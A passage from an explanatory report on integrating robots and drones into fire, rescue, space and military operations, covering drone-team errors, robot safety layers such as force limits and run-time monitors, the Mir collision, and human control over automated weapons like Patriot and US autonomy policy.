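During the response to Hurricane Ian, authorities issued a temporary flight restriction on 30 September to keep out aircraft that weren't involved. Manzini and his colleagues report that it only partly solved the problem, and they blame the lack of central control over crewed and uncrewed flights. They advise drone teams to contact the organisers of crewed flights early. They also ask teams to record every encounter, because nobody can otherwise tell which arrangement causes the fewest interruptions.

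### Robot teams in two fire departments

Squads on loan for a week have to fit into an organisation they barely know, and often have to trust people they have just met. A city fire department, however, can build its robot team into its normal command structure. McNabb (2026), in *FDNY Explores Convergence of Robotics for Public Safety Operations*, describes how the Fire Department of New York (FDNY) does this. Its team has an operator, an observer who watches for safety, a specialist who manages the data, and an officer who interprets the data and reports conclusions to the incident commander instead of passing on the video.

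When a 24-inch steam main leaked near Grand Central Station, the department sent drones and a four-legged robot towards it because it was too hot for people to approach. The robot's heat readings helped responders find the exact source, so repair crews could order the right parts. This is the department's own account, and there is no estimate of how long the repair would have taken without the robots.

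The department uses its drones far more than its ground robots. It sends drones to every fire that needs a second alarm (a call for reinforcements), according to DroneXL (2025). ABC7 New York's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting* reports that the department's two robot dogs, introduced in 2022, had gone to only one emergency, a garage collapse in 2023, so the steam leak would be their second. Drone crews can therefore practise the full routine at ordinary fires, while the robot dogs' operators have to get nearly all their practice in training.

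Drone pilots need a federal licence, but New York officials told Newsday that there is no national standard for training pilots in emergency agencies. In April 2025, the New York City Fire Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology held a three-day course for instructors from agencies across the region. Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *FDNY and NIST host 'Train the Trainer' event* (2025) describes standardising the use of drones and ground robots as one of the course's aims. If neighbouring agencies followed the same data rules in everyday work, they would have fewer habits to change during a disaster.

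The New York department has measured its equipment more clearly than its results. International Fire and Safety Journal's *FDNY expands autonomous drone technology for emergency response in New York City* reports that the department tested military-approved drones for cyber security and suitability, and used them to set performance benchmarks. These tests help the department choose a drone, but they don't show whether commanders make better decisions with one.

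The Los Angeles Fire Department values its firefighting robots most for keeping crews out of places they might not survive, according to Firehouse's *Firefighting Robots* (2026). That benefit is hard to measure because it consists of injuries that did not happen. A department could start by recording, each time it sends a robot in, whether the commander would otherwise have sent people. If the commander would have kept everyone outside anyway, the robot may have saved the building but did not make anyone safer.

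A Cincinnati police official said that drones made it unnecessary to send an officer 21% of the time, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR* (2026), which reports from a session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio. This figure is more useful than a count of flights because it measures a change in what the organisation did. But the department had moved officers from patrol to operate the drones, so the saving in staff is smaller than 21% suggests.

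### The US Army's robotic breach

Armies have to fit robots into operations that depend on precise timing. In April 2026, a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used robots to breach a defended trench in an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. A breach opens a path through wire and mines so that infantry can attack. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, calls the breach an infantry battalion's most dangerous moment.

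Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, records Bell's account of the exercise. It followed the Army's existing order of steps for a breach, with machines doing most of the work:

1. A larger drone released small attack drones against jammers and sensors.
2. Another 25 attack drones struck bunkers, machine-gun nests and fighting positions.
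3. A drone dropped smoke to hide the breach point.
4. Two drones carried explosives to cut the wire.
5. Two ground robots, each with a 28-pound (13-kilogram) charge, cleared the mines and the remaining wire.
6. The infantry went in.

Bell judged the breach a success and said its 35 drones and roughly 100 pounds of explosive cost less than three artillery barrages. But the defenders were simulated, so they could not adapt as the robots approached. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) also reports that each drone needed its own operator, and that Bell wants ground robots that get stuck less easily. The cost comparison appears to cover the munitions but not the operators. One successful run shows that the sequence can work, but not how often it would.

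Bell's experience with the organisation around the robots may be more useful to other units. Company commanders had kept an earlier drone, the Raven, on the ground because they feared losing something so expensive. The division now builds its own attack drones for about $750 each and has a workshop near the soldiers who use them. During live-fire training, soldiers still had to approach obstacles with a grappling hook, and the workshop then took three weeks to build one that a drone could drop.

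The brigade had the same kind of data problem that arose during Hurricane Ian, but on a much larger scale. In ten days at Fort Polk, its drones' sensors produced more than 25,000 reports, or about 100 an hour. The intelligence staff used a language model to sort them. Bell says this helped the brigade react faster than its opponents, but he does not say how many important reports the model missed or misread. He kept some work away from AI, including drafting the commander's intent and developing plans of attack.

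Bell also made units do their first live-fire runs without digital systems, after he saw a squad leader radio someone ten metres away. He put the technology back once soldiers had learned the basics. This gives a unit basic skills to rely on when the link or the robot fails, though he reports no comparison with units that trained the usual way.

### A leader course and a new command

Leaders who have never worked with robots may give them unsuitable jobs, as the task force at Ian did when it gave a mapping mission to a squad that could not map. In February 2026, the Army began a three-week pilot course at Fort Benning, Georgia, for officers and senior sergeants. Murnin (2026), in *Fort Benning trains Army leaders to integrate robotic and autonomous systems*, reports that students study ground robots in the first week, then drones, radio interference and the effects of terrain and weather,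 and finally leadership and ethics. Each week ends with a planning exercise. In the first exercise, an instructor plays an enemy who adapts to the student's plan. Murnin describes what graduates should understand but gives no test results. The best test of the course would be whether graduates' units later use robots better than units whose leaders did not attend.

The Army is also reorganising. On 1 October 2026, Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered it to create the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command and to add drone and robotics specialists to all applicable units, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army's FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command* reports that the command is a redesignation of one activated that February and will take over the work of several research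 and testing bodies. The Army had no details to give when Military Times asked how the changes would be funded.

Specialists placed in ordinary units can learn the unit's habits before an emergency, which is a practical advantage over keeping them all in a separate team. An opinion article in Small Wars Journal (2026) goes further and calls for a cell of experts in every battalion. But specialists scattered across many units may get less practice and have fewer colleagues to learn from. Fire and police squads made 44 of the 51 errors at Hurricane Ian, even though they presumably flew more often than the university and insurance squads, which suggests that knowing the robot is not enough.

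The new command's first trials could provide better evidence than the exercise at Fort Polk. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) reports that the Army's five corps will test different kinds of autonomous unit, including a breaching company. If the breaching company repeats its attack against soldiers who fight back, and an ordinary company attacks the same position, the Army could compare the two companies' simulated casualties, time taken and number of people needed.

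### Data staff, checklists and drills

Of the remedies, dedicated data staff are the best supported by evidence. In the Ian response, data managers corrected or worked around most of the 46 errors that did not cause a mission to fail. But they worked at the base and found a squad's mistakes hours after it had left the site. A specialist beside the pilot, as in New York, could catch a missing recording while there was still time to fly again. To avoid adding a person to every crew, squads could instead send one sample picture to the base before they pack up. A single picture takes far less capacity to send than a whole mission's data and would have revealed a tilted camera.

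A checklist could have caught all four failures at Ian by requiring squads to confirm that the camera was pointing the right way and that the drone had saved the first picture. Manzini and his colleagues likewise advise pilots to verify sensor settings before they start. But the squad that recorded nothing was already supposed to check its data after the flight. A checklist would therefore be safer if the software prevented squads from closing a mission before they had opened a picture.

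The evidence for drills and agreed operating plans is weaker, at least in the form used at Ian. The squads had both, including agreements that visiting agencies would follow the host's rules. Teams probably need to use the shared rules in ordinary work as well as in an annual exercise. They also need time with new equipment. Murphy recalls that a manufacturer's compulsory update introduced a dangerous bug during Hurricane Harvey, and she advises against bringing in new technology or software during an emergency. In November 2026, Lieutenant General Edmond Brown, the acting head of the Army's training command, said the practice of handing units new technology just before a major exercise was over, according to MeriTalk's *T2COM Chief*.

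Murphy and her colleagues also propose using the mission logs during the disaster instead of two years later. If several squads misname files on the first day, the task force leader can correct the problem at the next morning's briefing. If one squad's errors keep rising, the leader can find out whether it needs help or rest. Software could flag the pattern automatically, so the squad would be less likely to feel singled out. Nobody has tried this at a disaster, but it would take little extra work because data managers already keep the logs.

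## Preventing robots from injuring the people around them

During the response to Hurricane Ian, the drone squads' mistakes mostly caused delays and lost data. A mistake by a robot working beside a firefighter or inside a spacecraft could injure someone, so engineers use several layers of protection. They look for hazards before the mission, limit the robot's force and speed, equip it to detect people, add a monitor that can overrule its controller, and give people a way to stop it. Each layer depends on assumptions that may be wrong, so the others have to protect people if it fails.

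### Looking for hazards before the mission

In a hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong, rate how likely and how harmful each event would be, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. They may ask what would happen if each part of the robot failed, or start from an injury and work back to the failures that could cause it. Whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on the alternative. Marquez points out that robots may hurt astronauts, but that robots working outside a station also reduce the number of spacewalks, which are among the riskiest things astronauts do.

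The method depends on someone identifying the hazard and judging it correctly. In *Oberg 1994 Memo Warns NASA of Mir Collision/Depressurization Hazard*, James Oberg, then at NASA's Johnson Space Center, recounts reviewing a Russian safety report in October 1994 and finding its assessment of docking collisions inadequate. A cargo ship hit the Mir space station less than three years later.

One way to find more hazards is to use a red team, a group that looks for weaknesses in a plan by attacking it. Sheetz, Zemler and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning*, describe a version in which people and software do this together. They begin with a simple model of the robot's world, made up of states ("the sample is in the robot's hand") and actions ("store the sample"). They then repeat three steps:

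1. Software lists every change the model allows, as a state, an action and the state that follows. The team rules out the impossible ones and prepares for the unlikely ones.
2. Software lists what each action takes for granted. Storing a sample, for example, assumes that the robot can reach it.
3. A chatbot asks broader questions, such as whether independent sources list failures for this kind of work, and the team revises the model.

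The researchers tried this in eight settings, including a lunar habitat, a family home and two film plots. After five rounds in each setting, they gave a standard planning program 50 problems containing random failures. It found a safe plan for 350 of the 400. The results ranged from 50 out of 50 for household repairs to 32 out of 50 for a nuclear attack based on the film *The Iron Giant*. In a longer test with a Mars science team, improvement levelled off after about six rounds. A success here means that the model included a remedy for the failures the researchers had chosen, so the results don't cover hazards that they, too, had missed.

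The researchers also ran 12 trials with real robots. The arm at NASA's iMETRO facility responded properly in all seven of its trials. For instance, it abandoned its task when a person entered the workspace and asked for help when a sample fell out of reach. The humanoid Valkyrie succeeded in three of its five trials. It failed twice because it detected hazards by colour and the lighting changed how the colours looked. The arm's seven successes are weaker evidence than they seem, since a robot that failed a third of the time would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of succeeding seven times in a row.

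Humans also did less of the work than the method's name suggests. The chatbot asked the questions, ChatGPT proposed the changes, and one researcher narrowed them to between two and five at each step. Nobody compared the results with an ordinary hazard analysis by experts. For now, the method looks most useful as a low-effort way to produce a long list of hazards for experts to check.

### Limits on force, speed and area

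Limiting a robot's force and speed can protect people even from hazards nobody foresaw, because a weak, slow robot can do little harm. An international specification for factory robots that work beside people sets different force limits for different parts of the body. A robot may press on a hand with up to 140 newtons, about the weight of 14 kilograms, but on a face with only 65 newtons. In *Understanding Collaborative Robot Safety*, Garman (2018) advises engineers to calculate the robot's forces, set its controller to stay within the limits, and then measure the force at each likely point of impact.

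A robot may need more force for its job than a person can safely withstand. A design method described by Tech Briefs compares the minimum performance the task requires with the maximum force that people can tolerate. A robot that has to lift a casualty or force open a door may have no setting that satisfies both limits.

Injuries are easier to prevent with Astrobee, the free-flying robot on the space station. *Astrobee* (Alexandrov, Barlow and colleagues, 2026) describes it as "light, slow, and soft". It has a mass of about 10 kilograms, foam bumpers, and fans too weak to push it past 2.1 metres per second in the space available. The Astrobee team decided early on not to rely on software to control any hazard to the crew.

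A separate speed sensor cuts Astrobee's thrust at 0.5 metres per second, mainly to protect the inner panes of the station's windows. The energy of a collision rises with the square of the speed, so Astrobee carries about 22 joules at 2.1 metres per second, compared with 1.25 at the cut-off. Stopping it within the 13-millimetre thickness of a bumper would take an average force of about 1,700 newtons at the higher speed and 96 at the lower.

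The engineers designed the bumpers to keep the peak force below 556 newtons, the force that station equipment must withstand when an astronaut pushes on it. A blow of that size to the face could still injure someone. The engineers had no practical way to stop a fast-moving astronaut from hitting an eye socket on a corner of the robot, so they rounded and padded the corners. The crew hear about flights at their daily conference, and the station programme formally accepted the remaining risk.

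Robonaut 2, a humanoid that NASA sent to the station in 2011, needed more active protection. Ahlstrom, Diftler and colleagues explain in *Robonaut 2 on the International Space Station* that it had two independent ways to detect excessive contact, one using force sensors in its shoulders and the other torque sensors in its joints. Its arms moved more slowly when it used tools. A planned version with climbing legs would also constantly calculate its momentum and stop all its motors if that momentum reached a set limit, to avoid damaging the handrail it was holding.

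Electronic Design's *These Robots Are No Danger, Will Robinson* calls Robonaut 2 double-fault tolerant, meaning it should remain safe after any two failures. For instance, if an arm ran out of control and the shoulder sensors failed, the joint sensors could still stop it. But this works only if the failures are independent. If each check fails once in 1,000 uses, both should fail together once in a million uses. If a single cause, such as a power surge, disables both once in 10,000 uses, the risk is about 100 times higher. NASA's engineers therefore tested that each check still worked when the other had failed.

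These measures don't help much with heavy vehicles. A 500-kilogram supply robot moving at two metres per second carries 1,000 joules of kinetic energy, about 45 times as much as Astrobee at its fastest, and no bumper will make that harmless. The usual solution is to keep people out of the area where the robot operates. A factory can do this with a fence, but a rescue team can't, because the people it is looking for are already inside the area.

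### Detecting people in time to stop

Suppose a robot is driving at two metres per second when its camera picks up a casualty on the ground ahead. The distance it needs to stop is:

distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × braking rate)

A robot moving at two metres per second travels two metres while braking at one metre per second squared. An onboard computer that reacts in half a second adds one metre, for a total of three. If the robot has to wait three seconds for a stop command from its operator, it travels six metres before it begins to brake and needs eight metres in total.

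If a casualty is five metres away, the robot's onboard stop halts it two metres short of them. If the robot instead has to wait three seconds for an operator's command to stop, it hits the casualty at full speed half a second before the command arrives. A three-second wait is realistic for a robot on the Moon, where the signal delay alone accounts for most of that time.

| Speed | Stopping distance if the robot reacts in 0.5 seconds | Stopping distance if a command takes 3 seconds |
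|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 8 m |
| 1 m/s | 1 m | 3.5 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.4 m | 1.6 m |

Driving slowly shortens both stopping distances, but even at half a metre per second a remote stop takes about four times the distance of an onboard one. The protective stop therefore has to be on board. *An Autonomous Software Safety System for a Dexterous Space Robot* (Akin, Atkins and colleagues, 2004) reached the same conclusion for a robot arm in space, because signals are delayed, the arm's tip moves fast and people react slowly. Robonaut 2 ran its safety checks on processors inside its chest, so they kept working if it lost contact with every other computer.

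The figures in the table assume that the person stays still. Someone walking towards the robot at one metre per second covers 2.5 metres in the time the robot takes to stop from its top speed, so it has to detect them 5.5 metres away instead of 3.

They also assume that the robot recognises people. Lighting alone hid hazards from Valkyrie in a laboratory, and a rescue robot may have to recognise someone covered in dust and half buried. In an early test on the space station, Astrobee stopped when an astronaut moved into its path. But its operators do not use its obstacle-mapping software in normal flights, partly because it takes a lot of computing power and partly because the robot moves much more slowly than astronauts. Instead, they check that the path is clear before the robot moves. This is sensible for a robot whose collisions are mild, but it would be reckless for a heavy vehicle.

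### Monitors and learned controllers

A run-time monitor is software that can overrule the robot's main controller. Before each command takes effect, it predicts whether the robot could still stop safely afterwards. If not, the monitor switches to a backup behaviour, usually braking, that is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

If a monitor checks the robot in the example ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres between checks, so the monitor must start the backup while the casualty is at least 3.2 metres away. The robot will then stop in time whatever the main controller commands.

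This guarantee depends on accurate figures. On a wet floor where the robot can brake only half as hard, it would need 5.2 metres to stop and would hit the casualty at about 1.4 metres per second.

Monitors are particularly valuable for learned controllers, such as the one that flew an Astrobee in the APIARY experiment. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to the requirement it is meant to satisfy, but they cannot do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from a large set of numbers adjusted during training. A small change in what the robot senses can also sometimes produce a very different command.

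Testing alone is too slow to show that a robot's controller is safe. To be 95% confident that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 hours without a failure, and start again whenever they retrained it. Alexandrov and colleagues report just over 1,200 hours of live operations support in Astrobee's first six years, and at that rate the test would take about 150 years.

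Astrobee's designers made the crew's safety depend on the robot's low mass and weak fans rather than on its software. A bad controller could waste an experiment or damage the robot, but it could not change those physical limits. NASA therefore does not class the software as safety-critical, and outside researchers can replace parts of it without meeting many of the formal requirements. Robonaut 2 relied partly on software to protect the crew, and its engineers had to repeat a full set of safety tests every time they changed the code.

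Another approach is to let a learned system make suggestions that ordinary software checks. Phys.org's *Astrobee* (2025) credits Stanford researchers with the first demonstration that machine learning can safely guide a robot aboard the station. In that work, by Somrita Banerjee, Abhishek Cauligi and Marco Pavone, the network only proposed a route, whereas the one in APIARY controlled the robot directly. A conventional planning program used the proposal as a starting point while enforcing the safety limits. A poor proposal would therefore slow the planning, but the final route would still have to satisfy the limits. In some tests, the network's proposals cut the number of steps the planner needed by 50 to 60%.

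However, neither a monitor nor a planner can enforce a limit around something the robot has not detected, as Valkyrie's two failures show. If the detector that recognises people is also a neural network, adding a monitor moves the certification problem from the controller to the detector.

A safety monitor doesn't guarantee that the robot will finish its job. If the monitor raises too many false alarms, the robot will keep stopping, and a crew in a hurry may switch the monitor off.

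### When stopping is dangerous

An emergency stop is usually a button that cuts power to the motors through its own circuit, so it works even if the software has crashed. Someone has to see the danger and reach the button in time. In the CSIRO search tests, safety staff followed the robots for this purpose. Nobody can reach the button on a robot that is alone in a collapsed building, and a stop signal sent by radio can be delayed or interrupted like any other command.

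Cutting a robot's power with an emergency stop button is safe only if the robot is harmless without power. In orbit, Astrobee would keep drifting, so its normal stop command uses the fans to bring it to rest and hold its position. It shuts off the thrust and drifts only when more thrust might make matters worse, for example when it cannot determine its position or is moving too fast. On Earth, a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person next to it.

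Robonaut 2's arms had brakes that lock when the power fails, which can hold an arm and its load in place. Its designers left these brakes out of the climbing legs, partly because an astronaut might have to push the robot out of a hatchway in an emergency and could not overpower them. If the robot was moving at the time, the astronaut could deliberately bump it to trigger the force limits, which would cut the motor power and leave the legs free to move. This makes sense in orbit, where the robot has no weight to support, but on Earth, legs without power or brakes would probably buckle.

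In a rescue, the safest response depends on what the robot is doing. A robot holding a slab off a casualty must keep its motors on, while one standing in the only doorway should move out of the way before it stops. If a robot is carrying a wounded soldier along an exposed road in Ukraine, braking for every shape it cannot identify could get the soldier killed.

Engineers can give the robot a different backup for each situation. But the robot then has to recognise which situation it is in, and the backup system becomes too complex to check thoroughly. A reasonable compromise is to make braking the default and use the hazard analysis to identify the few situations that need a different backup.

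### The collision of Progress with Mir

NASA generally requires that a spacecraft's crew be able to override its automation, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The 1997 accident at the Russian space station Mir shows why that exception matters.

On 25 June 1997, Mir's commander, Vasili Tsibliyev, was docking an uncrewed Progress cargo ship by remote control when it hit the station and punctured a module. Air began to leak out, and the three crew members had about 28 minutes before they would have to leave. They sealed off the module in about 11 minutes.

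Progress normally docked automatically, using a Ukrainian radar system called Kurs. Russia was no longer sure it could get or afford Kurs, so controllers were testing whether a manual system could replace it at longer range. *Collision in Space*, an analysis of the human factors in the accident, explains how the test left Tsibliyev without the information he needed. Crews had previously taken manual control within 200 metres of Mir. In March, Tsibliyev took over at eight kilometres, got no picture from the cargo ship, and narrowly avoided a collision. Controllers thought the radar might have interfered with the video, so they turned it off for the June test, in which he took over at six kilometres. Turning off the radar also removed his readings of distance and speed.

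Tsibliyev had to judge the ship's speed from how quickly Mir grew on a television screen. At six kilometres, the planned speed of five metres per second would make the image grow by about 0.8% in ten seconds. The ship was approaching at 6.5 metres per second, which would make the image grow by 1.1%. That difference would be very hard to see even in a clear picture. Tsibliyev recalled in NASA's history of the programme that the station looked much like the clouds below it.

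He began continuous braking at about 250 metres, a minute before the impact, and the ship struck at about three metres per second. If it slowed steadily, those figures suggest it needed roughly 370 metres to stop, so the command came too late, as it did with the robot and the casualty.

Tsibliyev also made mistakes. In later simulations, the ship missed Mir in many cases when it was steered differently, or even when it was not manoeuvred at all. But he had had only two days of rest in four months, and had last trained in a simulator four months earlier. According to a NASA status report (1997), the collision happened shortly before a scheduled communications pass, so controllers probably could not help. Other cosmonauts who tried a similar approach in a simulator also missed the docking port or hit the station, though in many of those tests the ship was harder to steer than it had really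 been.

Human control was the weak safeguard at Mir largely because people had switched off the instruments it depended on. NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* urges engineers to analyse the failures that a new system can introduce and to prepare backup plans. An operator who takes over a search robot should therefore still see its distance from obstacles, speed and stopping distance. The monitor should also keep running under manual control. If the operator has to push through debris that the monitor treats as an obstacle, the robot could let her override the monitor, but only at very low speed.

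## Human authority over the use of force

Aboard Mir, Vasili Tsibliyev had manual control of the cargo ship but lacked the readings he needed to steer it. Similarly, soldiers who supervise automated weapons can have the authority to stop an attack but too little time or information to know when they should.

### Where a person can stand in an attack

Suppose an armed robot is guarding a bridge at night when a truck appears 900 metres away, driving towards it at 15 metres per second. The truck will arrive in 60 seconds, and the robot's software takes five seconds to classify it as hostile. The operator could have any of four kinds of authority:

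| Operator's role | What she has to know | Time she has | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing each target | What the truck is, who is in it and whether the rules let her fire | Up to 60 seconds, including the time to notice it and aim | The robot holds its fire |
| Approving the machine's choice | The same, plus what led the software to classify the truck as hostile | Up to 55 seconds | The robot holds its fire |
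| Watching with a veto | The same, plus the fact that the robot is about to fire | The veto period, for example 10 seconds | The robot fires |
| Setting limits beforehand | Who might use the road that night, and how well the software can tell them apart | Hours before the attack, but none during it | The robot fires |

Armies already use the first two arrangements with robots. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) describes ULTRA, a vehicle that drives itself across rough ground while a person remotely aims and fires its machine gun. In a trial at Fort Bragg, soldiers used an anti-drone turret that needed a person's authorisation to fire, according to Military Times.

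Requiring an operator's approval and allowing only a veto correspond to steps 5 and 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. They differ most when the operator is distracted or an enemy jams the link, because a weapon subject only to a veto can attack without a response from the operator. Soldiers often describe an operator who approves each attack as "in the loop" and one who can only veto it as "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these roles to the US categories of semi-autonomous and operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

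Setting limits gives the operator the most time to think, but she has to predict what will happen. If she allows the robot to fire on any truck after dark and the first truck is carrying wounded people, nobody can correct the mistake.

### Patriot's automatic mode

The best-documented failures of human authority over an automated weapon involve Patriot, a US Army system that uses radar and guided missiles to shoot down aircraft and other missiles. Patriot fires only if an operator approves when it is in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* notes that Raytheon, the manufacturer, has described the system as automated with a human override.

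In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work on air defence as an Army engineering psychologist. He explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to confuse one object with another. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

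That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for people to manage each interception. The Army was proud of Patriot's performance and increasingly relied on its automatic mode. In 1992, Hawley wrote a paper warning of the dangers, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired at all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. But they also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In a third incident, the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days (Defense Science Board, 2005), so Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft about once in 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few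 enemy missiles, the two shootdowns made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two Tornados were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun to descend when a Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the software's criteria, which the descending Tornado met, covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have.

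The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit display did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted identification system that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

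The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But if the object had been a missile, waiting could have killed the crew. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

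Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) gives less than ten seconds for the decision, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the Tornado's classification as a missile to its destruction. The two figures may cover different parts of the sequence. The crew had few ways to check what the Tornado was apart from its changing path, so more time would have helped mainly by letting them watch that path for longer.

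The ministry describes the crew as launching the missile, so approval may have protected the Tornado no better than a veto would have.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado's destruction, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but had them put their launchers on standby. The software could still select a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This added an approval step, but commanders now gave approval by ordering a launcher to ready status, which sounded like an order only to prepare.

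On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the engagement at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare them, but he either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier. The interceptor hit the jet and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

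Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). It said that operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft itself for a missile, and that the centre ordered two launches. Each report made operators at the other sites more confident. But agreement between two Patriot radars is weak confirmation if the same interference or software error can affect both. Neither account describes anyone checking the track against a different kind of sensor.

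The Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

### Why the right to veto gave little protection

To use a veto well, a person has to recognise a bad decision and be willing to overrule it. The Patriot crews had little information except the software's own classification. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, which taught them automation bias. It also put inexperienced people in key positions. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but its training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

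The crews' incentives also favoured firing. A crew could be dead within a minute if it vetoed an attack on a real anti-radiation missile, but it would have followed its orders if it fired on a target the software had misclassified. Major General Michael Vane, the commander of the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and few people can stay alert through that much boredom.

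For about two decades before Hawley's 2017 analysis, US air defences operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody had clearly defined. Hawley writes that officials considered the requirement met even if it involved little more than someone sitting at the controls. In his view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Hawley had a stake in this conclusion because he had predicted the problem in 1992. But the Defense Science Board also found that Patriot was operating largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. The board judged this approach suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

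The problem extends beyond Patriot. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence, examines the Patriot cases alongside three in which air defences shot down airliners, over the Persian Gulf in 1988, Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020.

### What the Army changed

As a first remedy after the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get that authorisation, so Hawley thinks the rule took Patriot out of the fight. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to intercept, so the rule's effect on missile defence was never tested. The rule was still in force in 2017.

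The Defense Science Board called for better identification equipment, a shared picture of the airspace and more control for operators. The Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's classifications. It also tested a larger coordination centre so that firing decisions would no longer be left to two people in a van.

In that test, mistaken shootdowns and the conditions that cause them were still far too common, according to Hawley. The soldiers had been poorly prepared, so the results may reflect their training more than the new centre. But ten years later he reported that similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events departed from the script, and that training was not much longer. The Army had given operators more authority without enough time to become experts. Hawley doubts that even good training can make people reliable supervisors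 of such a complex system.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which updated a directive from 2012. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

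The directive does not require a person to approve every target. "Appropriate" could mean that a person approves each target for an armed patrol robot but sets limits beforehand for a missile interceptor. This flexibility makes sense because an interceptor has much less time to act. But the word could become as meaningless as "positive human control" unless the department's tests and reviews establish what it requires.

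The directive requires realistic testing, hardware and software checks, and suitable training and tactics. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the department can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, explained in Breaking Defense (2023) that the group gathers information for the senior officials, who still make the decision.

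It is hard to tell how strict the review is because, according to Breaking Defense, the department had not sent any weapons through it as of 2019. The directive also exempts some supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, so a system like Patriot in automatic mode might not need the review.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the department 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version.

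Congress may put the existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would require those levels of judgment and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Putting the phrase into law would make it harder to remove, but someone would still have to decide what level of judgment is appropriate.

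US targeting doctrine predicts that people will move from approving attacks to monitoring them. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes an April 2026 revision that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems, and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements are compatible if the official was describing current practice and the doctrine describes what may replace it.

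### International wording

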